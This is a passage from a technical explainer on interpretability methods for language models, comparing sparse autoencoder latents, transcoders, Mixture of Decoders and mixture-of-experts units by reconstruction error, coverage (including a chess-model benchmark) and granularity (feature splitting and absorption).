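where $\hat{y}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means that the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average.

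Unexplained variance weights errors in all directions equally, even though a small error in a direction that later layers use can change the next word, while a large error in a direction they don't use is harmless. Researchers therefore also measure the spliced loss. They run the language model up to the layer in question, replace $y$ with $\hat{y}$, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure the cross-entropy of the predictions. The increase over the original model's loss measures how much the error worsens the predictions.

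Papers often convert this increase in loss to a percentage of loss recovered, by comparing it with the increase when the layer's output is deleted altogether. For example, if the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the autoencoder spliced in is 2.1 and the loss with the output deleted is 3.0, the autoencoder recovers 90%. This percentage depends both on the quality of the autoencoder and on how much deletion hurts the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and colleagues, makes a more demanding comparison, with the loss of models trained using less compute. Splicing an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised the loss to about the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Such a model would be much less capable than GPT-4, and an explanation based on those latents can't account for the difference.

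The autoencoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3 in 2026 did worst at layer 30 of 48, where they left a quarter of the variance unexplained. Middle layers are generally harder to reconstruct, as Gao and colleagues also found. Zhuo and colleagues evaluate their autoencoders by unexplained variance, so it is still unknown how much Qwen3's predictions would worsen if the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations at layer 30.

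In 2024 Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that the errors of autoencoders trained on dense language models have a lot of structure, so a researcher can't ignore these errors as random noise. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that adding latents will not remove the error. The part that a linear function couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the rest, but it still accounted for a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions. These results come from dense models and may not carry over to the output of an MoE layer.

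Low reconstruction error wouldn't prove that latents are faithful, for much the same reason that the exact sum doesn't prove that experts are. An autoencoder with a separate latent for every vector in its training data could reconstruct them all perfectly but would only be a list of examples. Sparsity and a limited dictionary size rule out that extreme case, but they don't ensure that there is only one good dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different latents.

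### Error nodes

Reconstruction error becomes harder to ignore when researchers trace a computation through several layers. Samuel Marks and colleagues do this with sparse feature circuits, and Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic do so with attribution graphs, which they introduced in 2025. In both methods, the graph's nodes are latents, and its edges estimate how much one node contributes to another or to the final prediction.

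A graph containing only latents would describe a model whose activations differ somewhat from the real model's, and the differences would build up from layer to layer. Both methods therefore add an error node wherever a dictionary replaces part of the model. The error node holds the difference between the true vector and its reconstruction for the prompt being studied, so the reconstruction and the error node add up exactly to the model's own activations.

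Error nodes in an attribution graph have no description. They can contribute to later latents, but they have no incoming edges, because the method does not explain what produced the error. If an important path runs through an error node, the explanation stops there. Researchers can use the share of influence on a prediction that comes from error nodes as a rough measure of how incomplete the graph is.

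Error nodes are another case in which an exact sum is easy to get, because any approximate description adds up once whatever it missed is included as an extra term. They are still useful because they show the numerical size of the missing part in the graph.

### Transcoders and layers trained as replacements

A sparse autoencoder works only from a layer's output, so its latents can't show how the layer produced it. A transcoder predicts that output from the layer's input, so a researcher can trace a connection through its weights, from the inputs that activate a latent to what the latent adds to the output. One would expect the transcoder to be less accurate, because it has to approximate the layer's computation, while the autoencoder only has to reconstruct an output it is given.

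Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, compared transcoders and autoencoders on dense models and found the opposite. They took the first four words of 512 texts and let each model continue them for 32 tokens, first unaltered and then with one layer replaced by a trained substitute. This test is hard to pass because one changed word usually alters everything after it. They print the openings of sixteen continuations, eight from GPT-2 and eight from Pythia-410M. The transcoder's opening was identical to the unaltered model's in three of the sixteen, and the autoencoder's in none. A skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, matched in two. Sixteen examples are too few to rank transcoders against skip transcoders, but the autoencoder showed no advantage from receiving the layer's output as its input.

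Their own method is a compromise between experts and transcoders. The Mixture of Decoders (MxD) has a router and thousands of experts, but it is a separate layer that researchers train afterwards to reproduce a dense layer of an existing model. It starts by computing a full set of neurons, $z = \sigma(Ux)$, as many as in the original layer. A shared matrix $V$ turns these into a vector $Vz$ with one entry per output coordinate. The router gives a coefficient $a_n$ to each of $N$ experts and sets all but the top $K$ to zero. Each expert is just a vector $c_n$ of multipliers, one per coordinate, and the layer's output is

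$$\hat{y} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\,(c_n \odot Vz) = \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n c_n\Big) \odot Vz$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Sharing $V$ greatly reduces the number of parameters needed for a large number of experts. For one layer of GPT-2, the MxD has 21,490 experts. Storing a full 3,072 × 768 matrix for each expert would take about 51 billion parameters, while the shared form takes about 19 million. Including the neurons and the router, the MxD has 37.7 million parameters, the same as the transcoder with 24,576 latents that Oldfield and colleagues compare it with. Both are about eight times the size of the layer they replace.

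The design addresses a weakness of transcoders. A transcoder with only 32 active latents outputs a combination of 32 fixed directions, in a space that has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and more in larger models. Each expert in an MxD is a matrix that can write in every direction the original layer could. Oldfield and colleagues prove that an expert's matrix has the same rank as $V$ if none of the expert's multipliers is zero, and they find that the trained experts have nearly full rank.

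MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders were each trained on 480 million tokens, for layers of four dense models with up to 3 billion parameters. MxDs had a lower spliced loss than both kinds of transcoder at every level of sparsity tested. The advantage was greatest with few active units, where the loss was clearly worse with transcoders but barely changed with MxDs, and the MxDs' normalised reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. In the printed continuations, the MxD matched the unaltered model's opening in eleven of sixteen cases.

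This is strong evidence that MxDs imitate the layer well. It is much weaker evidence that their experts are faithful units, because the neurons $z$ are dense and every expert uses all of them. If one expert were always active, with a constant coefficient and equal multipliers, the formula would reduce to $Vz$, an ordinary dense layer of the original width. An MxD could therefore reach a very low loss while its sparse experts contributed almost nothing. Oldfield and colleagues found that trained MxDs do develop one expert that is shared across tokens and performs a common base transformation, leaving the other $K-1$ for what is specific to a token. In their ablations, MxDs without a shared expert were only slightly less accurate, so the sparse experts can perform a substantial part of the computation. But accuracy also depends on copying the dense part. For Llama-3.2-3B, an MxD with the same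 kind of gated neurons as the original layer had nearly ten times less error than one with ordinary neurons. Other tests, such as probing and steering, are needed to show whether the experts correspond to anything meaningful.

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) asks whether ordinary dense layers are effectively mixtures of experts, and its results also show that a dense component matters. Boix-Adsera trained small replacement networks for the middle layers of three dense models, the largest being Pythia-410M. The sparse replacements had 10,000 or 100,000 experts with one neuron each, plus a small dense network that ran on every token. In some cases they explained as much variance as dense replacements with eight times as many active neurons. For Pythia-70M, with 256 active neurons in total, a replacement with only routed experts left 3.0% of the variance unexplained.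 Giving half of the neurons to the dense part reduced this to 2.3%. These errors are much smaller than those of the Qwen3 autoencoders, but 256 active neurons for Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional residual stream is a far milder restriction than 100 latents for 2,048 dimensions.

Boix-Adsera's theory describes an idealised case in which each expert is also a latent. It assumes that the vectors entering a layer are sums of at most $k$ entries from a large dictionary whose directions are nearly orthogonal, as in the superposition picture. An MoE layer can then approximate any linear function of these vectors with one single-neuron expert per dictionary entry, running only the $k$ experts whose entries are present. The expert for the direction $v$ measures how much of $v$ the input contains and writes the function's output for that amount.

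As a control, Boix-Adsera also trained the replacements on random inputs, drawn for each layer from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. On these inputs, the sparse networks had almost no advantage over the dense ones. So a sparse description captures how the layer behaves on the inputs it usually gets, and might fail on inputs that the rest of the model seldom produces. A sparse autoencoder has the same limitation, while the experts of a trained MoE model are exact on any input.

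A fitted layer becomes fully faithful only if a developer permanently replaces the dense layer with it and deploys the result. If the replacement is an MxD, its experts are then parts of the new model, and their outputs sum exactly to the layer's output. Oldfield and colleagues give this as a reason to care about low loss. The reconstruction error becomes a difference in behaviour between the old model and the new one, and users experience any resulting drop in performance, as they do with MoE-X, Monet and MoWE.

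### Splitting a latent over the experts

In an MoE layer, researchers can also combine the two kinds of unit. Zhuo and colleagues do this by substituting the weighted sum of expert outputs into the autoencoder's encoder. Let $u_j$ be the output of expert $j$ and $W_i$ the row of the encoder matrix that belongs to latent $i$. For an active latent,

$$f_i = W_i \cdot y + b_i = W_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j g_j u_j\Big) + b_i = \sum_j g_j\,(W_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

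The last step uses only the linearity of the dot product. The term $g_j\,(W_i \cdot u_j)$ is expert $j$'s contribution to the latent.

In an example with invented numbers, the output has two coordinates, three experts run, and the latent has $W_i = (1, 2)$ and $b_i = -0.5$.

| Expert | Router weight $g_j$ | Output $u_j$ | $W_i \cdot u_j$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (4, −1) | 2 | 1.0 |
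| 2 | 0.3 | (2, 4) | 10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1.0 |

The contributions sum to 3.0, and adding the bias gives an activation of 2.5. The usual computation gives the same result, since the layer's output is $y = (2.4, 0.3)$ and $W_i \cdot y = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0$ before the bias. Expert 1 has the highest router weight but contributes a third as much as expert 2, because most of its output points in a direction that doesn't affect the latent. In Qwen3, too, contributions to latents are much more concentrated on a few experts than the router weights are.

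This split is exact for each token and each active latent, but using it to describe what an expert does in general is again an approximation.

One reason is the TopK step, which keeps only the highest-scoring latents. The value 2.5 splits exactly into contributions, but whether TopK keeps it depends on the scores of the other million latents. The experts' contributions to this latent therefore don't fully explain why it is active.

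Zhuo and colleagues also discard negative contributions, because a latent that an expert suppresses strongly enough is inactive and never enters the data. Statistics on suppression would therefore include only the weak cases. They rescale the positive contributions to sum to one. In the example, expert 1 gets a share of 25%, expert 2 gets 75% and expert 3 gets nothing, although the activation would be 3.5 without expert 3's contribution. On average, 2.1 of the eight experts that run have their contribution set to zero at layer 4, 1.3 at layer 30 and 1.6 at layer 46.

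They average the shares over 1.5 billion tokens to get one figure for each pair of expert and latent. The shares sum to one on every token where the latent is active, so a token where it is barely active counts as much as one where it is strongly active. They treat an expert as a main driver of a latent if its average share is at least 20%. If the example were typical, experts 1 and 2 would both qualify, but with a cut-off of 30% only expert 2 would.

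The exactness also says nothing about whether the latent is a good unit. The algebra works for any row $W_i$, including one filled with random numbers, so a meaningless direction would split over the experts just as neatly. The latents have to earn their place in some other way, and Zhuo and colleagues list reconstruction error, feature splitting and feature absorption among the limits of their method. (In absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its case.)

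The split also doesn't predict the effect of switching an expert off. Without expert 3, the router would normally pick the next-best expert and rescale the weights, so the activation would not simply rise to 3.5.

The same algebra could help with the part of the output that the autoencoder misses. Given which latents are active on a token, each of them is a linear function of $y$ plus a constant, and so are the reconstruction $\hat{y}$ and the error $y - \hat{y}$. The error therefore splits exactly over the experts, apart from a constant term. At layer 30 of Qwen3, where a quarter of the variance is unexplained, this would at least show which experts the missing part comes from, even where no latent describes it.

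## Coverage: how much of the model the units account for

The experts' contributions sum exactly to the output of an MoE layer, but much of a model's computation happens outside these layers. A unit can also be part of the computation without matching any concept a researcher could name. Coverage therefore means both how much of the computation a set of units accounts for and how many of the concepts the model represents have their own unit.

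### Which parts of the model the units reach

Experts exist only in MoE layers, so a dense model has none. In an MoE layer, they account for the FFN update but not the attention update, which is the only way information moves from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a model continues "Marie grew up in Lyon, so her first language was" with "French". A researcher might find an expert in a late layer that raises the score of "French", and could calculate exactly which vector it added. But the expert can only do this if attention has already brought information about Lyon to the last token, and the experts don't account for that step. They also don't account for the residual stream as a whole, which holds the original token and every update so far.

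Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on any vector they can record. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained them on the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream of every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. They also trained skip transcoders for every feed-forward layer. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released autoencoders for every layer of seven models. Two of the seven, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, are MoE models, but the team trained only on the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out this limitation in a comparison of open suites, and its own suite adds attention and feed-forward outputs for the chat versions of Qwen3 models.

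| Units | FFN or MoE update | Attention update | Residual stream | MoE models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Every MoE layer | No | No | All |
| Latents from Zhuo and colleagues | Three layers | No | No | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Latents from *Qwen-Scope* | No | No | Every layer | Two |
| Latents from McDougall and colleagues | Every layer | Every layer | Every layer | None |

None of these sets of units covers all of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its 6,144 experts account for the FFN update in all 48 layers. The Qwen Team's latents describe the residual stream in all 48 layers, including attention's contributions, but a latent by itself shows only that a feature is present, not which component wrote it. Zhuo and colleagues' latents describe what the MoE layer wrote, but in only three layers.

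Dictionaries also skip some tokens. The Qwen Team removed extremely long activation vectors from the training data because they made training unstable. Most of these came from two of the dense models, often at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the team did not specify the length above which it removed vectors. Both Gemma Scope suites exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. A researcher therefore can't assume that a dictionary describes every position, whereas the experts' outputs sum to the layer's output at every position.

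### What it costs to reach more of the model

Training autoencoders for a whole model takes a lot of compute. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the first Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. The recorded activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk, and the dictionaries had hundreds of billions of parameters. Gemma Scope 2 was larger. A machine-written summary by Endigest gives about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion parameters, but these figures are less certain.

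Dictionaries that span several layers need even more compute. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents of each layer can write to all later layers, so the computation in a naive implementation grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced this to roughly linear growth, but still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

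The Qwen Team's description of training gives no compute figure, but the size of its dictionaries gives an idea of the compute needed. The wider of its two sets for Qwen3-30B-A3B has 131,072 latents per layer. The encoder and decoder matrices together hold about 537 million weights per layer, or about 26 billion across all 48 layers, nearly as many as the model itself. Dictionaries of a million latents, the size Zhuo and colleagues used, would need about 206 billion weights to cover every layer.

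Experts need no additional training, so the only cost is labelling them. Herbst and colleagues' method takes one description per expert, or 6,144 for the whole of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The wider set of latents in *Qwen-Scope* would need 6.3 million, about a thousand times as many. Labelling the latents would describe more of the model, but the difference in cost is large enough to determine which option an academic group can afford.

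Combining the two units can take far more labelling than using experts alone. To describe the 128 experts of layer 30, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents per expert and had GPT-5.5 describe each latent. That is up to 256,000 descriptions, about 40 times as many as labelling every expert in the model directly would take.

Researchers who are looking for a particular concept can avoid most of this work. They collect texts that show the concept and texts that don't, compare each latent's average activation on the two sets, and inspect only the few latents that differ most. The Qwen Team describes this contrastive method as one of two standard ways to find latents for steering a model. But it can find only concepts that researchers thought to look for, and one of the main reasons for training a dictionary is to find concepts they didn't anticipate.

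Another way to save compute is to train the dictionary on very little text. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, an MoE model much larger than Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained 28,672 latents on 200,000 activation vectors, recorded at the input to the layer 7 router while the model worked on one simulated laboratory task. That is about seven vectors per latent, and about one vector for every 16,000 tokens that Zhuo and colleagues used. Such a dictionary may be good enough to study the model's reasoning on this task, but there is no reason to expect it to cover anything else.

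### The chess test

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a model of ordinary text ought to represent, so it is hard to count the ones a dictionary misses. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using models trained on records of board games. Its chess model has 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on 16 million human games written as text. Its input contains only the moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", yet it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it presumably tracks where the pieces are.

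The board provides the missing list. There are 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece (six for each colour), which gives 768 yes-or-no properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". The coverage score measures how well single units match these properties. To turn a unit into a detector, the researchers say that it is "on" when its activation $f_i(x)$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest activation it ever reaches. They then measure the detector's F1 score for a property. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the detector's positives that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). For each property $g$ in the list $G$, they take the best score over all units and over ten values of $t$, and then average:

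$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

where $\phi_{i,t}$ is the detector made from unit $i$ with threshold $t$. A score of 1 means that every property has a unit that detects it perfectly.

A second score, board reconstruction, allows several units to detect the same property. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every unit that detects some property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece is on a square whenever any unit for that property is on, and compute the F1 score of the whole predicted board.

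The two scores can differ widely. Suppose the knight is on f3 in 200 positions, and a latent is on in 40 positions, 38 of which have the knight there. The latent has a precision of 0.95 but a recall of only 0.19, which gives an F1 of about 0.32. Five such latents, each on in different positions, would together identify 190 of the 200 cases with 10 false positives, for an F1 of 0.95. A dictionary that split every property this way would score badly on coverage but very well on reconstruction.

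Autoencoders trained on the residual stream after layer 6 showed much the same pattern, with a best coverage of 0.48 and a best reconstruction of 0.85. As a control, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of the model with random weights. These scored 0.11 and 0.01, so the latents reflect something the model learned about chess. They also trained linear probes, classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict a property from a weighted sum of the raw activations. The probes scored 0.98 on both measures. Probes need the properties to be specified in advance, so they aren't a competing way to discover concepts, but their scores show that nearly all of the information was available to the autoencoder.

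The score also depends on what the researchers count as a chess concept. Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that is active whenever a rook threatens a queen, anywhere on the board. This latent is arguably more useful than a detector for one piece on one square, but it matches none of the 768 properties. The researchers tested such strategic properties separately, but they had to choose those by hand too.

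### Wide layers and MoE-X on the chess test

Yang and colleagues used the same scores to study what makes a model's own neurons readable, starting with dense models. They trained 8-layer chess models whose feed-forward layers had 2 to 16 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Coverage rose as the feed-forward layers got wider. It also rose when they widened the residual stream, but widening only the feed-forward layers used parameters more efficiently. The widest model, with 8,192 neurons per layer, scored 0.53. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents, trained on a model with feed-forward layers a quarter as wide, scored 0.45. The two setups had a similar total number of parameters.

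This is good evidence that a model's own neurons can match a dictionary, but it is not evidence about experts, because the 16-times-wide model was dense. The two sets of units also describe different things, since the neurons belong to one feed-forward layer and the autoencoder read the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all layers up to that point. The neurons also had an advantage in number, because the coverage score takes the best of 8,192 neurons for each property but the best of only 4,096 latents. Using the best autoencoder that Karvonen and colleagues trained on their similar chess model, which scored 0.48, narrows the gap from 0.08 to 0.05.

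Yang and colleagues then varied how many neurons are active, either using ReLU or keeping only the top few. Sparser activity usually improved coverage, more so in larger models, but the sparsest settings were not the best, and they found no rule for the best setting.

These results motivated MoE-X, whose layers are wide and sparse. For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues gave each model the same number of active parameters. The dense models had 4,096 neurons per layer, and MoE-X and the Switch Transformer each had the same number across their two active experts. All the models predicted moves about equally well, with validation losses between 0.209 and 0.216.

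| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| PEER (very many one-neuron experts) | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Best autoencoder from Karvonen and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.85 |

The autoencoder in the last row comes from a different experiment, with a separately trained model, and is the best of several hundred. With that caveat, MoE-X roughly equals it on reconstruction but has lower coverage. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X beats their autoencoder with the same total number of parameters, but theirs was weaker than the best one available.

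Nearly all of the improvement in coverage comes from the ordinary MoE layout. Going from the dense model to the Switch Transformer adds 0.068, and going from there to MoE-X adds only 0.004. The special features of MoE-X mainly improve reconstruction, and most of that gain comes from ReLU, which raises reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 with an ordinary router. Part of the gain from the MoE layout may again come from having more neurons, since an MoE layer with 16,384 neurons offers four times as many candidates per property as the dense layer. But having more units isn't enough to improve the scores, as PEER and Monet scored below the dense GELU model on both coverage and reconstruction.

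Yang and colleagues also gave MoE-X a head start by training it from the weights of a trained dense model, a technique called upcycling, because each expert sees only a fraction of the data and would otherwise be undertrained. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, it scored 0.398 on coverage and 0.657 on reconstruction, compared with 0.377 and 0.674 for a dense model that they trained for longer. The MoE design by itself therefore gave a small gain in coverage and none in reconstruction.

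These figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The dense model with 8,192 neurons reached 0.53, higher than any MoE model in the table, including those with twice as many neurons. The two experiments may have differed in ways that affect the score, but as they stand, the numbers are clearer evidence for making layers wider than for using experts.

The MoE-X and Switch scores are all for neurons multiplied by their router weights. Whole experts could not do well on this test, because a layer with eight of them has far too few units for 768 properties. MoE-X's results therefore can't support the claim that an ordinary model's whole experts cover its concepts.

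### What dictionaries miss

Dead latents make a dictionary smaller than it seems, but the auxiliary loss has mostly solved this problem. The Qwen Team used this loss and found a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its autoencoders.

A dictionary can lack concepts that the model represents even if every latent is alive. McDougall and colleagues list this among the open problems for their suite, noting that wider autoencoders capture some features that narrower ones miss completely. Standard measures such as sparsity and loss recovered may not reveal the gap. In the chess experiments, dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on both, but the larger ones scored better on coverage and reconstruction.

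For language models, the closest thing to the chess test is a comparison of probes. If a dictionary isolates the concepts that a model uses, a classifier should learn more easily from the latents than from the raw activations, particularly when examples are few or noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two on more than 100 datasets and found no improvement from using latents. Probes on latents did poorly when the test data differed from the training data, and the latents failed to represent some complex concepts. Sparse probes also did worse on dictionaries with fewer active latents. Earlier studies had reported an advantage for latents, but it disappeared against stronger baselines.

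These results count against using latents as classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about coverage. An autoencoder computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain any information that the activations lack. They could outperform the activations only by presenting the same information in a more convenient form, and the researchers concede that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage. A dictionary could therefore cover the tested concepts well and still only match the baselines. The failures on complex concepts are more worrying, because the activations contained the information but the dictionary did not provide it in usable form. The researchers also discuss a 2025 study in which modified probes on latents beat the baselines on safety-relevant data, but those probes could use several tokens at once, while the baselines used only one.

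### What experts miss within their own layers

Experts leave gaps in coverage even in the layers that have them. DeepSeek-R1's expert layers, for example, have 256 experts that the router chooses from and one shared expert that runs on every token. The shared expert's output is part of the exact sum, but knowing that it ran is uninformative, and a description of the tokens it runs on would have to cover all text. Dictionaries have the same problem with latents that are active too often, but researchers can address it during training. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty that removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

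Even in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared experts, the average expert runs on about 6% of tokens, while the average latent in the dictionaries that Zhuo and colleagues trained is active on at most 0.01%.

A list of the experts that ran also overstates how many of them mattered. At layer 30, Zhuo and colleagues ranked the eight running experts by how much they contributed to each active latent. The largest contributor supplied 51% on average and the smallest 0.5%, although the router's own weights are far more even. The number of times the router picks an expert can therefore include many tokens on which that expert does almost nothing.

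Some features don't seem to belong to any single expert. Under the 20% cut-off, 13.6% of the latents at layer 30, or about 143,000, have no main driver, compared with 7.0% at layer 4 and 3.7% at layer 46. Either several experts contribute to the feature on each token, or different experts contribute on different tokens, and the averages can't distinguish the two. In both cases, a researcher who read only the descriptions of single experts would be likely to miss these features.

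Olson and colleagues had a related difficulty when they looked for experts in DeepSeek-R1 that specialise in kinds of reasoning. They first looked at which experts ran most often on words such as "Wait" and "hypothesis", but the same experts also ran on "reactor", "microscope" and "frequency", which are just the objects in the laboratory task. They then used their small autoencoder to find a latent that was strongly active on "Wait", and examined ten tokens that activated it, including "bet", "probably" and "attempt". Experts 89, 133 and 136 were each among the five most frequent experts for at least seven of the ten tokens.

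Olson and colleagues conclude that these experts specialise in a pattern of thought, but it is at least as likely that they run on most of the text in this task, whatever the model is doing. The ten tokens also include "3", "It" and "output", and expert 89 was one of those that ran on "reactor" and "microscope". Comparing these experts with the ones that run on tokens where the latent is inactive would help settle the question.

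## Granularity: how finely the units divide a layer's work

Training a larger sparse autoencoder usually improves coverage, but it also changes what the individual latents represent. Some of the added latents represent concepts that the smaller autoencoder missed, while others subdivide concepts it already had. The granularity of a description in latents therefore depends partly on how many latents the researcher chose, whereas the model's developer sets the number of experts before training.

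### Feature splitting

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, that latent split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting using a task with a known answer, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples and then a new word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at that word. In one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, two latents matched the probe for "L", one active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with a capital "L".

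To measure splitting, they train a classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that shrinks its weights, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights. They then train a new classifier on those $k$ alone. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents clearly raises the F1 score, the concept is probably split. Suppose 60% of the tokens starting with "L" are lowercase, and one latent fires on exactly those tokens while the other fires on exactly the rest of the "L" tokens. The lowercase latent alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, for an F1 of 0.75, and adding the other latent raises the F1 to 1.

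Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify. For some purposes, two latents for "L" are more useful than one.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because a latent can appear to track a feature well while missing some cases. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to represent words that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", a word that Gemma can spell and that the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

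Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 was supplying the "S" direction in place of latent 6510. The cosine similarity between its direction and the probe's direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction. They switched off one latent at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 changed this measure far more than switching off any other latent, but had little effect after they removed the probe's direction from it.

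The sparsity requirement explains why this happens. Whenever the feature "short" is present, so is the feature "starts with S". Suppose the two features have directions at right angles and each has strength 1. With a separate latent for each, the dictionary needs two activations of 1, which sum to 2. A single latent for "short and starts with S", with its direction scaled to length 1, needs one activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both options reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the combined latent incurs a smaller penalty on total activation, and in a TopK dictionary it uses one of the K active latents allowed instead of two. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short".

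Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent stopped responding wherever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions.

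The "short" example also shows how to detect absorption. A researcher looks for tokens where a probe finds the concept but the main latent is inactive, then for another latent whose direction overlaps with the probe's and that has a large effect when switched off. Chanin and colleagues turned this into a metric and found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of openly released ones. Varying the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it. But like the chess scores, the method works only for concepts specified in advance.

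Because of absorption, a researcher can't conclude from an inactive latent that its concept is absent. Experts could show a similar pattern. If a layer had one expert for code in general and many for particular languages, the router might leave out the general expert whenever eight others scored higher. But an expert that the router leaves out contributes nothing to the output, so its inactivity is part of the model's computation. Latent 6510's inactivity on "short" instead comes from the dictionary, since the model's activations at that word still contain the "S" direction.

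### Why no dictionary size is the right one

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that splitting is a symptom of a more general problem. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find such a set.

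To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared them by "stitching". An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can add one latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and see whether the squared error falls. If it falls, the latent is novel and carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it rises, the latent is called a reconstruction latent, because the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they classified each latent by its direction's highest cosine similarity to any latent direction in the smaller autoencoder. For GPT-2, they treated latents below 0.7 as novel.

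By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it is active, the smallest dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary's error is therefore partly due to missing concepts. Across the eight dictionaries the error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, and the last doubling in size still reduced it from 1.21 to 1.14, so even the largest dictionary was missing something.

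Latents in larger dictionaries are less likely to be atomic, however. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its "blue square" latent combines two simpler units.

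Leask and colleagues looked for compound latents by training a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It was trained to rebuild the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". To check the breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

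This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those components. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. We would also expect an "Einstein" direction to overlap with "German" if the model had a separate unit for Einstein that retrieved the fact about his origins, so being able to decompose a direction doesn't show that the model computes it from those parts.

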